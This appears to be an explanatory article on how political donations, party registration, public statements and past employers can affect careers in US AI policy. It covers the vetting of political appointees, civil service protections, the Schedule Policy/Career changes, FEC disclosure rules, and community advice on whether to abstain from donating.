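# Staying bipartisan and avoiding partisan signals in US AI policy careers

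## Which US AI policy jobs depend on party?

Most people who work on AI policy in Washington work for a member of Congress, a congressional committee, a federal agency, the White House or one of the think tanks that advise them. Some of these employers choose staff by party, while others are legally barred from doing so. Career advisers therefore tell newcomers who might want to work for either party to avoid partisan signals. These are discoverable facts that can be taken as evidence of loyalty to one party, such as a donation, a party registration, a public statement or a past job.

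In *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours warns that prior associations with one party, including donations, effectively lock a person into that party for many roles. They may also rule out political appointments while the other party holds the presidency. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, calls the review a medium-depth investigation and gives no cases or figures for this claim, so it is only an informed judgement. For practical detail, 80,000 Hours refers readers to a careers site run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The 80,000 Hours job-board profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, describes Horizon as a non-partisan nonprofit that develops talent for technology policy.

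*Considerations around career costs of political donations* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) is a guide from the forum LessWrong, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that funds and staffs part of the AI safety field. Stein-Perlman knows the guide's author but does not name them. The author had spoken to several experts and people with first-hand experience, and wrote mainly for technical people who could do specialised government work and have no strong party loyalty. These readers have the most option value to protect, meaning the benefit of keeping future choices open. People who can only picture working with one party have much less to lose, and the guide tells them to go ahead and donate to that party's candidates.

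A nonpartisan person or body takes neither party's side, while a bipartisan effort involves people from both parties, who may be openly partisan. For example, a bill with one Republican and one Democratic sponsor is bipartisan even if the two aides who negotiated it are party loyalists. AI policy can therefore have support in both parties without everyone who works on it being neutral.

### Political appointees and civil servants

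Political appointees are officials chosen by the White House who normally leave when the administration changes. The White House's Presidential Personnel Office (PPO) recruits and screens candidates for these jobs, and openly checks their loyalty. Civil servants are career employees who keep their jobs across administrations. President Trump has created a category between the two, Schedule Policy/Career, for policy-related career posts with weaker job protections.

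| Type of post | Approximate number | Party in hiring | When the presidency changes party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed appointees, who head agencies and their main divisions | 1,300 | Decisive | Leave |
| Presidential appointees without confirmation, mostly in the White House | 500 | Decisive | Leave |
| Noncareer senior executives, who manage inside agencies | 750 | Decisive | Leave |
| Schedule C appointees, in more junior policy or confidential roles | 1,835 | Decisive | Leave |
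| Schedule Policy/Career employees | 8,000 | Barred on paper | Stay, with little protection from removal |
| All federal employees, nearly all of them career staff | 2.1 million | Barred by law for career posts | Career staff stay |

The first three counts come from the guide. They fit the total of roughly 4,000 appointees per administration in *Ready to Serve*, a resource for would-be appointees from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. The Schedule C figure is newer and higher than the guide's roughly 1,500. It comes from *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, also from the Partnership, and MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, dates it to the end of January 2026. Together, the counts suggest a total nearer 4,400.

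That total is hard to check against official sources. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, defines the four types in *Periodically Listing Updates to Management* and notes that the PPO helps approve noncareer executives. The official directory, *Plum book 2020* (2021), lists over 9,000 posts, but it includes every post open to appointment without competition, and career officials hold many of them.

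Appointees are about one federal employee in 500, and only a tiny fraction of their posts involve AI. They matter to AI policy because, according to the 80,000 Hours review, they shape strategy and direction while civil servants mostly implement existing rules. That influence ends with the administration, and many appointees leave sooner. Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* found that 24.6% of the non-Senate-confirmed appointees Trump brought on in his first 18 months had already left, compared with 18.4% under Biden and 20.4% under Obama. These departures create vacancies, so a candidate acceptable to the party in power doesn't have to wait for an inauguration. Trump has made about 160 non-Senate-confirmed appointments a month since January 2026.

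Civil servants keep their posts when the administration changes, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, since promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time. Its advisers think the path is better for people who are already fairly senior or have a strong record from outside the civil service. Even the White House employs many career staff. According to 80,000 Hours' earlier guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, about 225 of the roughly 2,000 people in the Executive Office of the President are appointees. The administration expects the other staff to advance its policies too, whatever their private views.

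### The law on party in civil service jobs

Under the Civil Service Reform Act, agencies may not hire or refuse to hire career staff because of political affiliation, so a donation to the losing party is legally irrelevant to an application for an analyst's job at the Commerce Department. Practice can differ from the law, though. The LessWrong guide reports speculation that the Trump administration has used donations to test applicants for career posts, which would be illegal, but considers systematic checks unlikely. Agencies also have political cultures, and the law doesn't stop colleagues from noticing where a newcomer used to work. According to 80,000 Hours, outsiders often see the State Department as leaning left and the Department of Homeland Security as conservative.

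The Hatch Act restricts federal employees' political activity while they hold the job. According to PolicyRisk, a reference site, they may take an active part in campaigns in their own time, but not on duty, in a government building, in uniform or in a government vehicle. They also may not use their official authority to interfere with an election, solicit political contributions or, in most cases, run as a party's candidate. Penalties range from a reprimand to removal and a ban of up to five years from federal employment. Stricter limits apply to career senior executives and staff of the intelligence agencies, who may not campaign for a party even off duty. Ordinary donations are still lawful under these rules. A civil servant can therefore fully comply with the Hatch Act and still build up a record that the PPO would later hold against them.

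The best evidence on whether civil service protections worked comes from the economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, who found little turnover among career staff when the White House changed party. Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically* explains that they identified employees' party by matching names in federal personnel records against a commercial national voter database from L2. L2 uses machine learning to estimate party in states that don't record it, so some of the labels are guesses. In an interview quoted by The Patriot Post (2025), Xu took the low turnover to mean that "civil service protections work, shielding career civil servants from political interference".

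A columnist at The Patriot Post, a conservative opinion outlet, draws the opposite conclusion from the same finding. The columnist argues that the protections shield partisan staff from the result of an election, leaving a Republican president with a divided administration. That complaint is close to the official case for Schedule Policy/Career. The research predates 2025, so it describes a system that the administration has since begun to change.

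### What has changed since 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revived the idea of a class of policy staff with fewer civil service protections. The White House estimated that it would cover 50,000 people. *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*, a briefing by the law firm Holtzman Vogel, compares that estimate with a workforce of 2.1 million. OPM's final rule took effect on March 9, 2026, the American Institute of Physics reported (AIP 2026). On June 3, Trump signed an order with a 229-page list of posts. The order covered far fewer people than the White House had estimated, so older career guides, including the LessWrong one, overstate the size of the class about sixfold.

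*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts over 4,800 positions on the list of transferred positions at 54 major agencies, held by about 8,000 employees. According to OPM's director, 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Commerce is among the five departments with the most transfers. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the bureau that administers chip export controls, but Bednar's totals are for whole departments and do not show how many of the positions involve AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which shapes how agencies buy and use AI, had 137 positions on the list and a workforce of 518.

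Trump's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (The White House), directs agencies to fill these jobs "based on merit and not political affiliation", but it exempts them from the procedures that protect other career staff from removal. His stated reason is that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could dismiss someone for serious misconduct. Political discrimination is still banned. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, enforces that ban for most career staff, but OPM (2026) has made the employing agencies responsible for enforcing it for Schedule Policy/Career staff. An employee who suspects a political firing must therefore complain to the agency that fired them, whose leaders are political appointees.

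This changes the tradeoff that 80,000 Hours describes. A civil service career becomes valuable for AI policy at the senior grades, where tenure is now weakest. The order makes it easier to remove people, but there is so far no evidence that agencies fill these posts by party.

The courts and the next president will decide how long the arrangement lasts. Biden cancelled an earlier version soon after taking office in 2021. Several unions and advocacy groups have sued over the current one, and the plaintiffs in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) renewed their challenge on June 24. One of the legal difficulties, according to the Congressional Research Service's March report *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), is that OPM left it to the president to move the posts, and the president, unlike an agency, does not have to give notice and take public comment first. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce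 Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* quotes an official as saying there are no plans for now to add more job titles. Bednar still expects more. He reads the short list as a litigation strategy, in which the administration wins first on the posts that fit the statute best.

Hiring also changed in May 2025, when OPM told agencies to put four essay questions on every job announcement from GS-05, a junior grade, upwards. One of them, which the Democratic congressman Stephen Lynch (2025) quoted in a letter of protest, asked how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Critics called it a loyalty test. Within weeks OPM partly retreated. According to PEER, a group that had filed a complaint about the essays, OPM's new guidance was that agencies should not score the answers and should treat them like a cover letter. OPM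 also warned hiring managers against using them as an "ideological litmus test", as reported in Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge* (2025).

The question stayed on application forms for another year, and the unions' lawyers said it appeared in over 70,000 postings. On September 11, 2026, George O'Toole, a federal judge in Boston, blocked it. *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026) quotes his view that the unions would probably show "no legitimate governmental interest" in applicants' political beliefs. OPM had defended the question as optional. The block holds while the case proceeds, according to a statement from the plaintiffs' side, *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026). It does not fully protect people who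 applied before the ruling. *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reports that O'Toole found he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had.

A third dispute concerns career staff outside the new schedule. The administration has claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, lets it fire them regardless of the civil service statute. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October (Wagner 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

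Political appointees have also taken over some work from career staff. Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned* documents political staff in the offices that run budgets, technology and procurement, where career employees used to do the job. The number of career senior executives fell by 30% in the first year of Trump's second term. For someone hoping to influence AI policy from a senior career post, that drop may matter as much as any rule change.

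### Congress

Apart from political appointments, jobs in Congress depend on party more than any others. The 80,000 Hours review describes them as "pretty much always partisan". This applies to both personal staff, who work for one member on a wide range of issues, and committee staff, who specialise and do more of the drafting. Staffers almost always pick a party and stay with it. Congress is also one of the easier places to start because most offices ask for few formal credentials, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. A newcomer may therefore have to choose a party in their first serious job, before they know which later jobs they will want.

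Committee staff have more influence over AI policy than personal-office staff, but how much they have depends on whether their party controls the chamber. The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills come to a vote. The November 2026 midterms will determine which party has those powers in each chamber when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. For example, the House Science Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. If the House majority changes, the committee's current minority aides will write the bills that advance. Minority work still builds skills and contacts. It probably has more influence in the Senate than in the House, since Senate rules let a single member stall legislation or extract concessions.

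The Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office also support Congress, and their staff are required to be nonpartisan. Analysts there write for both Republican and Democratic offices, so a loud partisan record would make their work harder, even if it didn't count against them in the interview.

### Think tanks, contractors and fellowships

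Some think tanks plainly belong to one side and others are strictly neutral, so no single rule covers them all. The LessWrong guide says that hiring managers at think tanks occasionally look at party affiliation and donations. Even where nobody asks about party at the start, the choice of think tank can matter later, because new administrations recruit heavily from think tanks that share their outlook, and junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government. A job at an aligned institute therefore helps an applicant with one party and hurts them with the other. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a February 2026 newsletter from 80,000 Hours, makes the general point that affiliation is a prerequisite for some jobs and a barrier to others.

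Contractors and federally funded research centres, of which RAND is the best known, do technical and policy work for agencies without being part of them. According to 80,000 Hours, many people with government careers spend time at these organisations, some of them while their party is out of power. The organisations therefore suit partisans as well as people who have never picked a side.

Fellowships pay for a period of policy work and can let applicants skip much of the slow federal hiring process. Horizon, which runs one, is non-partisan, but a fellow who goes to a congressional office works for a Republican or Democratic member, whose name goes on the fellow's CV.

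## How much can a political donation cost a career?

A campaign donation is the easiest partisan signal for a recruiter to check, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes donors' names in a searchable database. The harm to a career depends heavily on the job. People in the field say small donations have ended bids for political appointments, while applicants for technical civil service jobs seem to face little harm. Nearly all of this evidence is second-hand, and the main numerical estimate is one person's guess.

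### How a gift becomes public

Federal candidates and political action committees (PACs) report all their income to the FEC, but they don't have to name every donor. As Baker explains in *Tony McDonald v. FEC challenges itemization of certain conduit contributions* (2025), they must itemise a donor's gifts only once these total more than $200. The total is counted per election cycle for a candidate's own committee and per calendar year for other committees. Each itemised entry lists the donor's name, address, occupation and employer. Someone who posts a $50 cheque to a campaign and gives nothing else can therefore stay out of the database.

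Online donors usually lose that protection. Many give through ActBlue, the Democrats' main fundraising platform, or WinRed, its Republican counterpart. Both are PACs that act as conduits, forwarding money to the candidate the donor picked. The FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018) states that a conduit PAC must disclose every earmarked gift "regardless of amount", with the donor's name and mailing address. ActBlue confirms in *The Small-dollar Donor's Guide to FEC Filings* that it itemises every federal donation. WinRed classes everything it handles as earmarked, so the same rule applies.

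Tony McDonald, general counsel of a county Republican Party in Texas, gave $1 to the Democratic presidential candidate Marianne Williamson through ActBlue in 2019. In 2023 he gave $50 to another federal candidate, and says he kept the gift under $200 partly because he expected to stay anonymous. Both gifts became public, and he sued. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case in *McDonald v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) because he had not shown that publication had harmed him. The judges did not decide whether the disclosure rule is constitutional, and noted that he could still give directly to a campaign without triggering it. McDonald asked for a rehearing in April, but the FEC's summary of the case still lists the dismissal as the outcome.

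Gifts to nonprofits usually leave no public record, because neither charities (501(c)(3)s) nor advocacy groups (501(c)(4)s) generally have to disclose their donors publicly. Charities may not support candidates, while advocacy groups may do some campaigning as long as it isn't their main activity. Charities do have to report large donors to the Internal Revenue Service, and a federal appeals court upheld that rule on November 25, according to *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors* (Beihl, 2026). The IRS generally keeps those names confidential, so the ruling doesn't give recruiters any new records to search. But indirect support does less for a candidate, and the LessWrong guide that Stein-Perlman reposted estimates that it is usually over five times less effective than a direct donation.

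Giving through a friend doesn't legally keep a donor's name private. A friend may forward a gift, but must report the original donor to the FEC within 30 days, and the FEC publishes the report. If the friend passes the money off as their own, both people are taking part in a straw donation, which federal law bans because it defeats disclosure and lets donors evade contribution limits. Anonymous cash is legal only up to $50, and campaigns have little reason to bother with it.

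### Small gifts and political appointments

In *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* (May 2025), Filan reported that several people who work in AI governance had told him that people were accidentally ruling themselves out of AI policy positions with very small donations, particularly ones under $10. Since $3 does very little for a candidate, he suggested that anyone unwilling to give more than $100 should consider giving nothing. He said his evidence was that people had told him this and it seemed right, and he gave no specific cases.

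The main reply agreed with him and put the threshold higher, probably much higher for people actively pursuing policy careers. It also listed exceptions. A further gift does little harm if the donor has already given to the same party, although larger and more recent gifts are slightly worse. A gift also does little harm if the donor would never serve under the other party anyway. This could be because they have poor people skills, have otherwise disqualified themselves from government, have a permanent online record of criticising that party, or couldn't stomach working for it. The commenter asked people in the last group to consider whether they would really turn down a few years in an exceptional job.

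The most specific story is in the LessWrong guide, published in October 2025, whose author had heard that a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier stopped someone from getting a fairly important political appointment. The author had heard many similar stories about appointees but none about civil servants. The guide is based on conversations with about seven policy people, and its author, a technical person, asks readers to treat it with caution. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an item set the bar too high or too low. The story gives no name, agency or date, so nobody can check whether the $25 was decisive, but it is consistent with the open loyalty screening for political appointments.

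The same author thinks candidates can overcome small donations, especially if the money didn't go to a direct opponent of Trump. People in the policy world also told the author that some important appointee posts were hard to fill because all the best candidates had given to Democrats. If that is right, the White House sometimes leaves a post vacant rather than appoint one of them.

The best-documented case comes from outside AI. In May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman to run NASA, just before the Senate was due to vote. According to the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's decision to yank NASA nominee*, White House officials cited his registration as a Democrat and over $322,000 in gifts to Democrats since 2010. Republican congressional aides and industry insiders suspected another motive, a feud between Trump's advisers and Elon Musk, who had lobbied for Isaacman.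 White House officials denied this. According to CBS News's *Trump re-nominates billionaire Jared Isaacman to run NASA after previously sidelining him*, Trump later objected to Isaacman's Democratic ties and also said it was inappropriate for a close friend of Musk to run NASA, which is such a large part of Musk's business. The donations may have been a pretext, convenient because they were already on the public record. Isaacman says he had disclosed them before he was nominated.

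### Why giving to both parties doesn't make a donor neutral

FEC records show that Isaacman had given some money to Republicans, but this did not help him. Trump still complained that he had "never contributed to a Republican before". The LessWrong guide suggests this holds generally, because someone screening for loyalty looks for support for the other side, and a matching gift to their own side doesn't cancel it. The guide says that to make up for a past donation, a person would probably need a good story about a change of heart, no earlier switch of party, and gifts to the new party about five times as large.

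Isaacman gave $2 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to CNN's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. That is about six times his reported giving to Democrats. He gave half of it in September, and Trump nominated him again in November. The Senate confirmed him 67 to 30, according to Astronomy's *Senate confirms Isaacman as NASA administrator* (2025). Trump and Musk had also made up by then, so it's unclear how much the money helped.

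A commenter on Filan's post knew of someone who gives to both parties to lobby their member of Congress on AI. Another commenter doubted that congressional offices look up small donations before reading a constituent's letter. The guide suggests that people who want to keep the option of appointee jobs give only to the party they prefer. It describes Republicans as the much safer choice, though the Trump administration also dislikes donations to Republicans who have opposed the president.

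### Civil service and technical posts

The guide estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder to become a civil servant under the current administration. It doesn't define "harder". If it means that the chance of an offer falls by a fifth, an applicant with a 10% chance would drop to 8%. The guide suggests that lacking a security clearance is about as large a disadvantage. The effect of a donation is probably larger for more prominent posts.

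According to the guide, donation history doesn't matter much for technical and engineering posts below leadership level. It caused "a little fighting", but mostly didn't affect hiring. This finding rests on one trusted contact in the federal government who had dealt with such cases under Trump. An engineer who wants to test models at CAISI therefore has much less to fear from an old donation than someone who hopes to lead CAISI.

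Career staff can still be asked about their donations. In January 2025, incoming Trump officials asked career staff at the National Security Council about their votes, political contributions and social media posts, according to WHYY's *Trump team questioning civil servants at National Security Council* (2025). The council is part of the White House and works unusually closely with the president, so this is weak evidence about ordinary agencies.

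Donating doesn't help a career much either. Civil service recruiters don't favour donors, and for would-be appointees a donation is only one of many ways to build ties to a party, though donations above $1 million may be an exception. A spouse's donations can also count against a candidate for the most heavily scrutinised appointments, but less than the candidate's own.

### Working through the quiz

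The guide advises people who are seriously considering a policy career and are open to working in a Republican administration not to make any political donations. It gives the same advice to students who are unsure of their plans. The one exception is that people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years, and who don't want a political appointment under a Democrat, can give to Republicans only. Everyone who isn't planning a policy career is asked to take a quiz, and the guide advises those who score 11 or more not to give to Democrats.

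The quiz measures how well someone would fit into a Republican administration. A security clearance is worth 4 points, or 2 if the person could expect to get one. Being willing to work for Trump despite a pay cut of $100,000 or more is worth 3. Suppose a 35-year-old US citizen with a PhD is willing to do that (3), could get a clearance (2), works respectfully across the political spectrum (1) and could fit into a Republican culture (1). Citizenship, age, the PhD and general reliability add a point each, for a total of 11. Donations then reduce the score as follows.

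| Donation history | Points lost or regained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11 |
| $25 to a Democratic House candidate in 2025 | 1 for any gift to Democrats, 1 for the last four years | 9 |
| $3,500 to the same candidate | As above, plus 1 for reaching $1,000 | 8 |
| $25 to Clinton in 2016 | 1 for any gift to Democrats, 2 for a gift to Clinton, Biden or Harris | 8 |
| $25 to Harris in 2024 | As for Clinton, plus 1 for the last four years | 7 |
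| $1,000 to Harris in 2024 | As above, plus 1 for reaching $1,000 | 6 |
| $1,000 to Harris in 2024, then $5,000 to Republicans | As above, with 1 point regained | 7 |

The quiz takes off 5 points for a $1,000 gift to Harris, 4 of them for the first $25. It takes off nothing more above $1,000, so a donor who has decided to accept the damage might as well give enough to help the candidate. The guide's author advises people who plan to give less than $500 a year not to donate. Stein-Perlman's own note suggests that people planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 should consider giving either nothing or more than that. The quiz probably exaggerates how little the size of a donation matters, since its author also thinks that bigger donations are harder to overcome.

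A past donation also weakens the case for abstaining in future, because abstaining only protects an option that the donation has already made less valuable. The $25 gift to Clinton lowers the 35-year-old's score from 11 to 8, below the cut-off, so the author's advice changes from holding back to donating freely. Someone who would otherwise score 15 still has 12 after the same gift, and should still abstain. The author calls the recommendation "kind of silly", since some factors really multiply rather than add, but thinks it beats half an hour of unaided thought for most people. The weights are the author's own judgement and don't come from hiring data.

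### The case against abstaining

If everyone who understands AI safety avoids political donations to protect their career, the politicians who champion it lose their natural donors. Large super PACs also spend money to punish some of these politicians for their support. The guide raises this problem and is partly meant to get hesitant people to donate. Stein-Perlman is firmer and thinks the direct effects of large donations strongly outweigh the personal downsides for almost everyone.

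Abstaining is also open to an objection of principle, because an administration that punishes people for supporting its opponents gets what it wants if they stop in advance. The guide concedes that strong versions of the career worry are "a little like giving into blackmail", and expresses strong sympathy for this view but leaves it out of scope. The objection has more force against a general norm of abstaining than against one person's decision, since White House screeners won't drop a loyalty test because a single engineer defied it. A general norm could do real harm because the guide allows the people best suited to a Republican administration to donate to Republicans. If many people followed it, the loyalty test would shift AI safety money towards the party that applies it.

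One case in this dispute was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act and was running for Congress as a Democrat. Neyman asked for donations to Bores in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), and Marcus Abramovitch argued in the comments that the career risk was negligible. "Nobody cares", he wrote, because people don't look up each other's donations. He added that a donor could easily defend a gift made because of AI risk, and that JD Vance had called Trump "America's Hitler" and still became his vice president.

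A commenter called Dicentra replied that this was false, and irresponsible advice for anyone who might seriously enter government. People working in government had told Dicentra that the Trump administration was illegally checking applicants' records of support for Democrats. Dicentra had also looked up other people's donations, though not for hiring. Abramovitch then backed down on this point "by maybe 20%". Vance is a poor precedent for most applicants, since he won a Senate seat with Trump's backing before joining the ticket.

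Abramovitch's other argument is stronger. He thinks people far overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially in the next three years, and so give up real influence to protect their chances at a job they will never be offered. The guide largely agrees. In its author's experience, almost everyone who got a good government role had first established themselves in policy circles, which takes six to twelve months. An engineer who never does that work has little chance of a government role to protect by avoiding donations.

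According to the guide, only the few people best suited to government need to abstain from political donations. Its author expects, with 80% confidence, that between one and five people will at some point need to take a very senior government role that demands deep knowledge of AI and its risks. For the wider set of jobs, the author finds it hard to imagine needing more than 40 people while the government is still being picky. That is about 5% of those the author considers qualified, which implies a pool of some 800. The author wants extra candidates because some will drop out. The guide recommends that the top 30% of very senior people who would suit government keep their options open. Among everyone else outside policy, only the top 5% need to.

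These numbers depend on the author's assumption that a government in a hurry would relax its standards, citing the Manhattan Project, which hired Robert Oppenheimer despite his known Communist ties. Some experts who read the guide disagreed. They thought the government might one day need many people for very important work and still insist on loyalty, in which case far more than 40 clean records would be useful. Others thought the executive branch was so much more powerful than Congress that a job in the administration is worth more than any donation.

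### Records used against whole workplaces

A donation can also affect the donor's colleagues. One commenter on Filan's post pointed out that people trying to show that an organisation is partisan search its employees' contributions and publish what they find.

In *Political Discrimination Threatens U.S. Foreign Assistance*, Meisburger (2023) searched Federal Election Commission (FEC) records for donations by employees of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). He wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had run one of USAID's centres under Trump. He found about 13,100 contributions from 1,051 employees in 2019 and 2020. Democrats received 96% of both the contributions and the money. Most gifts were small, and the average was about $50. ActBlue processed 82% of the gifts to Democrats, and it reports the donor's name even for a $1 gift.

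Meisburger concluded that either the agency discriminated in hiring or conservative staff were afraid to donate publicly. He did not consider that people who choose careers in foreign aid may already lean Democratic. His figures also cover only employees who donated. If a quarter of an agency's staff donate and 96% of them favour one party, the records show that 24% of the staff lean towards that party and 1% towards the other, but not how the remaining three-quarters lean.

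Bethany Kosma, a former deputy chief of staff at USAID, left out that limit in a training video for future appointees from Project 2025, Heritage's plan for a conservative administration. She correctly cited the study's figure of 96% of donations, but then told viewers that "96% of your colleagues voted for the other candidate". Ballots are secret, and the study contains no data on votes. New appointees who believed her would assume that nearly every career employee they met had opposed the president, including the many who had never made a political donation.

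When USAID was already under attack, Elordi's *97% Of Political Contributions From USAID Employees Went To Dems* repeated the original study's count for the 2024 election, using only donors above $200. Small organisations are especially exposed because people can judge them by a few dozen donors. Meisburger called InterAction, a coalition of aid groups that describes itself as nonpartisan, "highly partisan", and supported this with donations from 29 employees, all to Democrats. An AI policy group that briefs both parties could face the same treatment. The LessWrong guide says, though, that its author knows of no case in which one person's donations hurt their ability to run an organisation that didn't work directly with the government, apart from very rich people who spent many millions on elections.

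## Do statements, employers and affiliations matter as much as donations?

For political appointments under Trump, a candidate's posts and past employers can matter as much as a donation. PPO officials have said that having worked for one of Trump's opponents disqualifies a candidate just as donating to that opponent does, and screeners have held up applications over a single hostile post. The clearest case in AI policy came in April 2026, when a researcher lost the top job at CAISI within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the administration. There is much less evidence about civil service and think-tank jobs, and most of it is general career advice.

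### How the White House vets appointees

Covington, a law firm that has advised nominees in Democratic and Republican administrations, told clients after the 2024 election that vetting starts with a search of public records, social media and other open sources. The transition team does this before the inauguration, and the Presidential Personnel Office and the White House Counsel's Office take over afterwards. Candidates then fill in long questionnaires, which may ask for all their published writings, major speeches, panel appearances and organisational affiliations. Some questions have no date limit, so an article in a student newspaper can count. Someone who once ran a university EA group would probably have to list that too.

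PPO officials said in early 2025 that they then interviewed candidates about eight times and sent anyone in a "gray area" to the office's director or deputy director, according to the Washington Examiner's *How White House ‘customer service’ office is handpicking Trump’s top hires*. The Los Angeles Times' *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025) reported that some applicants also needed references from people whose loyalty the administration already trusted.

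Candidates also complete the SF-86, a background form covering jobs, travel, finances, drug use and foreign contacts. It also starts the security clearance process if the post needs a clearance. Covington does not list party among the form's subjects, but investigators also talk to neighbours, relatives and colleagues. They are likely to look for anything that could embarrass the administration, including direct public criticism of the president. Lying to them is a crime. If a post needs Senate confirmation, the committees ask for more information.

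Recruiters can also look up party registration. Voter files include it in states that register voters by party, and commercial databases such as L2 compile this information nationally. Some of L2's labels are guesses, so a recruiter could see a party listed for someone who never chose one. The White House cited Jared Isaacman's Democratic registration among its objections to him.

### What the PPO looks for

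PPO officials told the Washington Examiner that having ever donated to or worked for Trump's 2024 opponents or political enemies automatically disqualified a candidate. But there were exceptions. Tricia McLaughlin, who had been communications director for Vivek Ramaswamy's primary campaign against Trump, became an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Ramaswamy had endorsed Trump after dropping out, which presumably made her past easier to forgive.

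Many candidates failed because of things they had said. Bloomberg reported (republished in Fortune, 2025) that screeners searched posts, op-eds and speeches for criticism of Trump or disagreement with him on subjects such as tariffs and Ukraine. Interviewers asked candidates who had won the 2020 election and which Trump policy they disagreed with. The Los Angeles Times found that a photograph with a Trump opponent was sometimes enough for screeners to reject or pause an application. These details come from anonymous sources, but a White House official confirmed to Bloomberg that the background check covers donations and online presence, so the main uncertainty is how often either one decides a case.

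The same Bloomberg sources knew of only one way past a red flag, which was for a cabinet member or another high-level official to vouch for the candidate personally. Senior officials were reluctant to use up political capital this way.

Avoiding partisan signals can protect a candidate from early rejection, but it doesn't give the PPO a reason to choose them. The transition's application form asked how applicants had supported Trump in 2024, offering choices such as fundraising and door-knocking, and interviewers asked one applicant about their moment of "MAGA revelation". Someone who has avoided talking about politics for ten years has no good answer to these questions.

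Ordinary Republican loyalty does not guarantee a job in the Trump administration. Trump's positions often differ from traditional Republican ones, so screeners treat party as an unreliable guide to a candidate's views. According to Fortune, former advisers to Mitt Romney and the Bush administrations can no longer easily get posts. White House spokesman Steven Cheung defended the screening by saying that private companies also want employees who support their mission.

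All these accounts date from the first months of 2025, when Sergio Gor ran the PPO. The White House later named Dan Scavino, another longtime Trump confidant, to succeed him. Kassel reported in Jewish Insider that the change raised questions about whether Gor's litmus tests would continue. A Democratic White House would look for different signals, but Covington describes the core process as fairly stable from one administration to the next.

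### The questioning of National Security Council staff

Trump's team also screened people who weren't appointees. Shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, it asked career staff at the National Security Council about their votes, donations and posts. ABC News' *Incoming Trump team questioning civil servants at NSC about their loyalty* describes most of these staff as specialists on loan from agencies such as the State Department, the FBI and the CIA, usually for one or two years. Only weeks earlier, some of the officials asking the questions had invited the same people to stay on.

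Two days after the inauguration, the administration sent about 160 of the specialists home during a review. It isn't clear that anyone's answers mattered, and even a spotless record might not have helped, because Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, had already said that all the staff on loan would go back to their agencies. He had also said that he wanted people "100 percent aligned with the president's agenda". Those sent back lost an influential placement but kept their career jobs.

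This broke with recent practice. Waltz's predecessor, Jake Sullivan, said Biden had inherited most of his council staff from Trump in 2021, and that they were very good. The questions also covered more than public records could show, since even a specialist who had never donated or posted anything had to decide whether to tell the new team how they had voted.

### Criticising a policy and attacking a party

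Advice to newcomers is usually to keep a low profile online. After about a dozen policy professionals spoke in a summer series on US policy careers for people interested in EA, the organiser came to think that it is usually worth keeping a low profile to preserve options. The organiser also warned against anything that might irreversibly harm a reputation or slow down a security clearance. One speaker suggested advocacy or journalism for people who really don't want to censor themselves. That choice can be hard to reverse, since policy employers may be suspicious of former journalists.

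Staying silent can also hurt a researcher's career, because much AI policy work consists of writing for the public and employers have little to judge if she has published nothing. A more workable rule is to criticise policies without attacking parties. Suppose one analyst writes that a new chip export rule sets its performance threshold too high and would help China train larger models, while another posts that Republicans wrote the rule because chip companies own them. Both oppose the rule, but the second has insulted the people she would be working for in a Republican committee office. That office could use the first analyst's work and perhaps hire her later.

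The distinction probably helps most in Congress, at think tanks and in the civil service. It helps less with the PPO, because Gor's team reportedly held disagreement over tariffs against candidates.

Old posts are hard to undo. Covington advises would-be nominees to think carefully and consult a lawyer before deleting anything, and to consider telling the vetting team about deletions even if nobody asks. If vetters later find that a candidate quietly removed a post criticising the president, they may withdraw the nomination or dismiss the person after appointment. A commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* made an exception for people with a permanent record of criticising a party. If the commenter is right, a bad enough posting history does at least as much harm as a donation.

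### Collin Burns and the CAISI directorship

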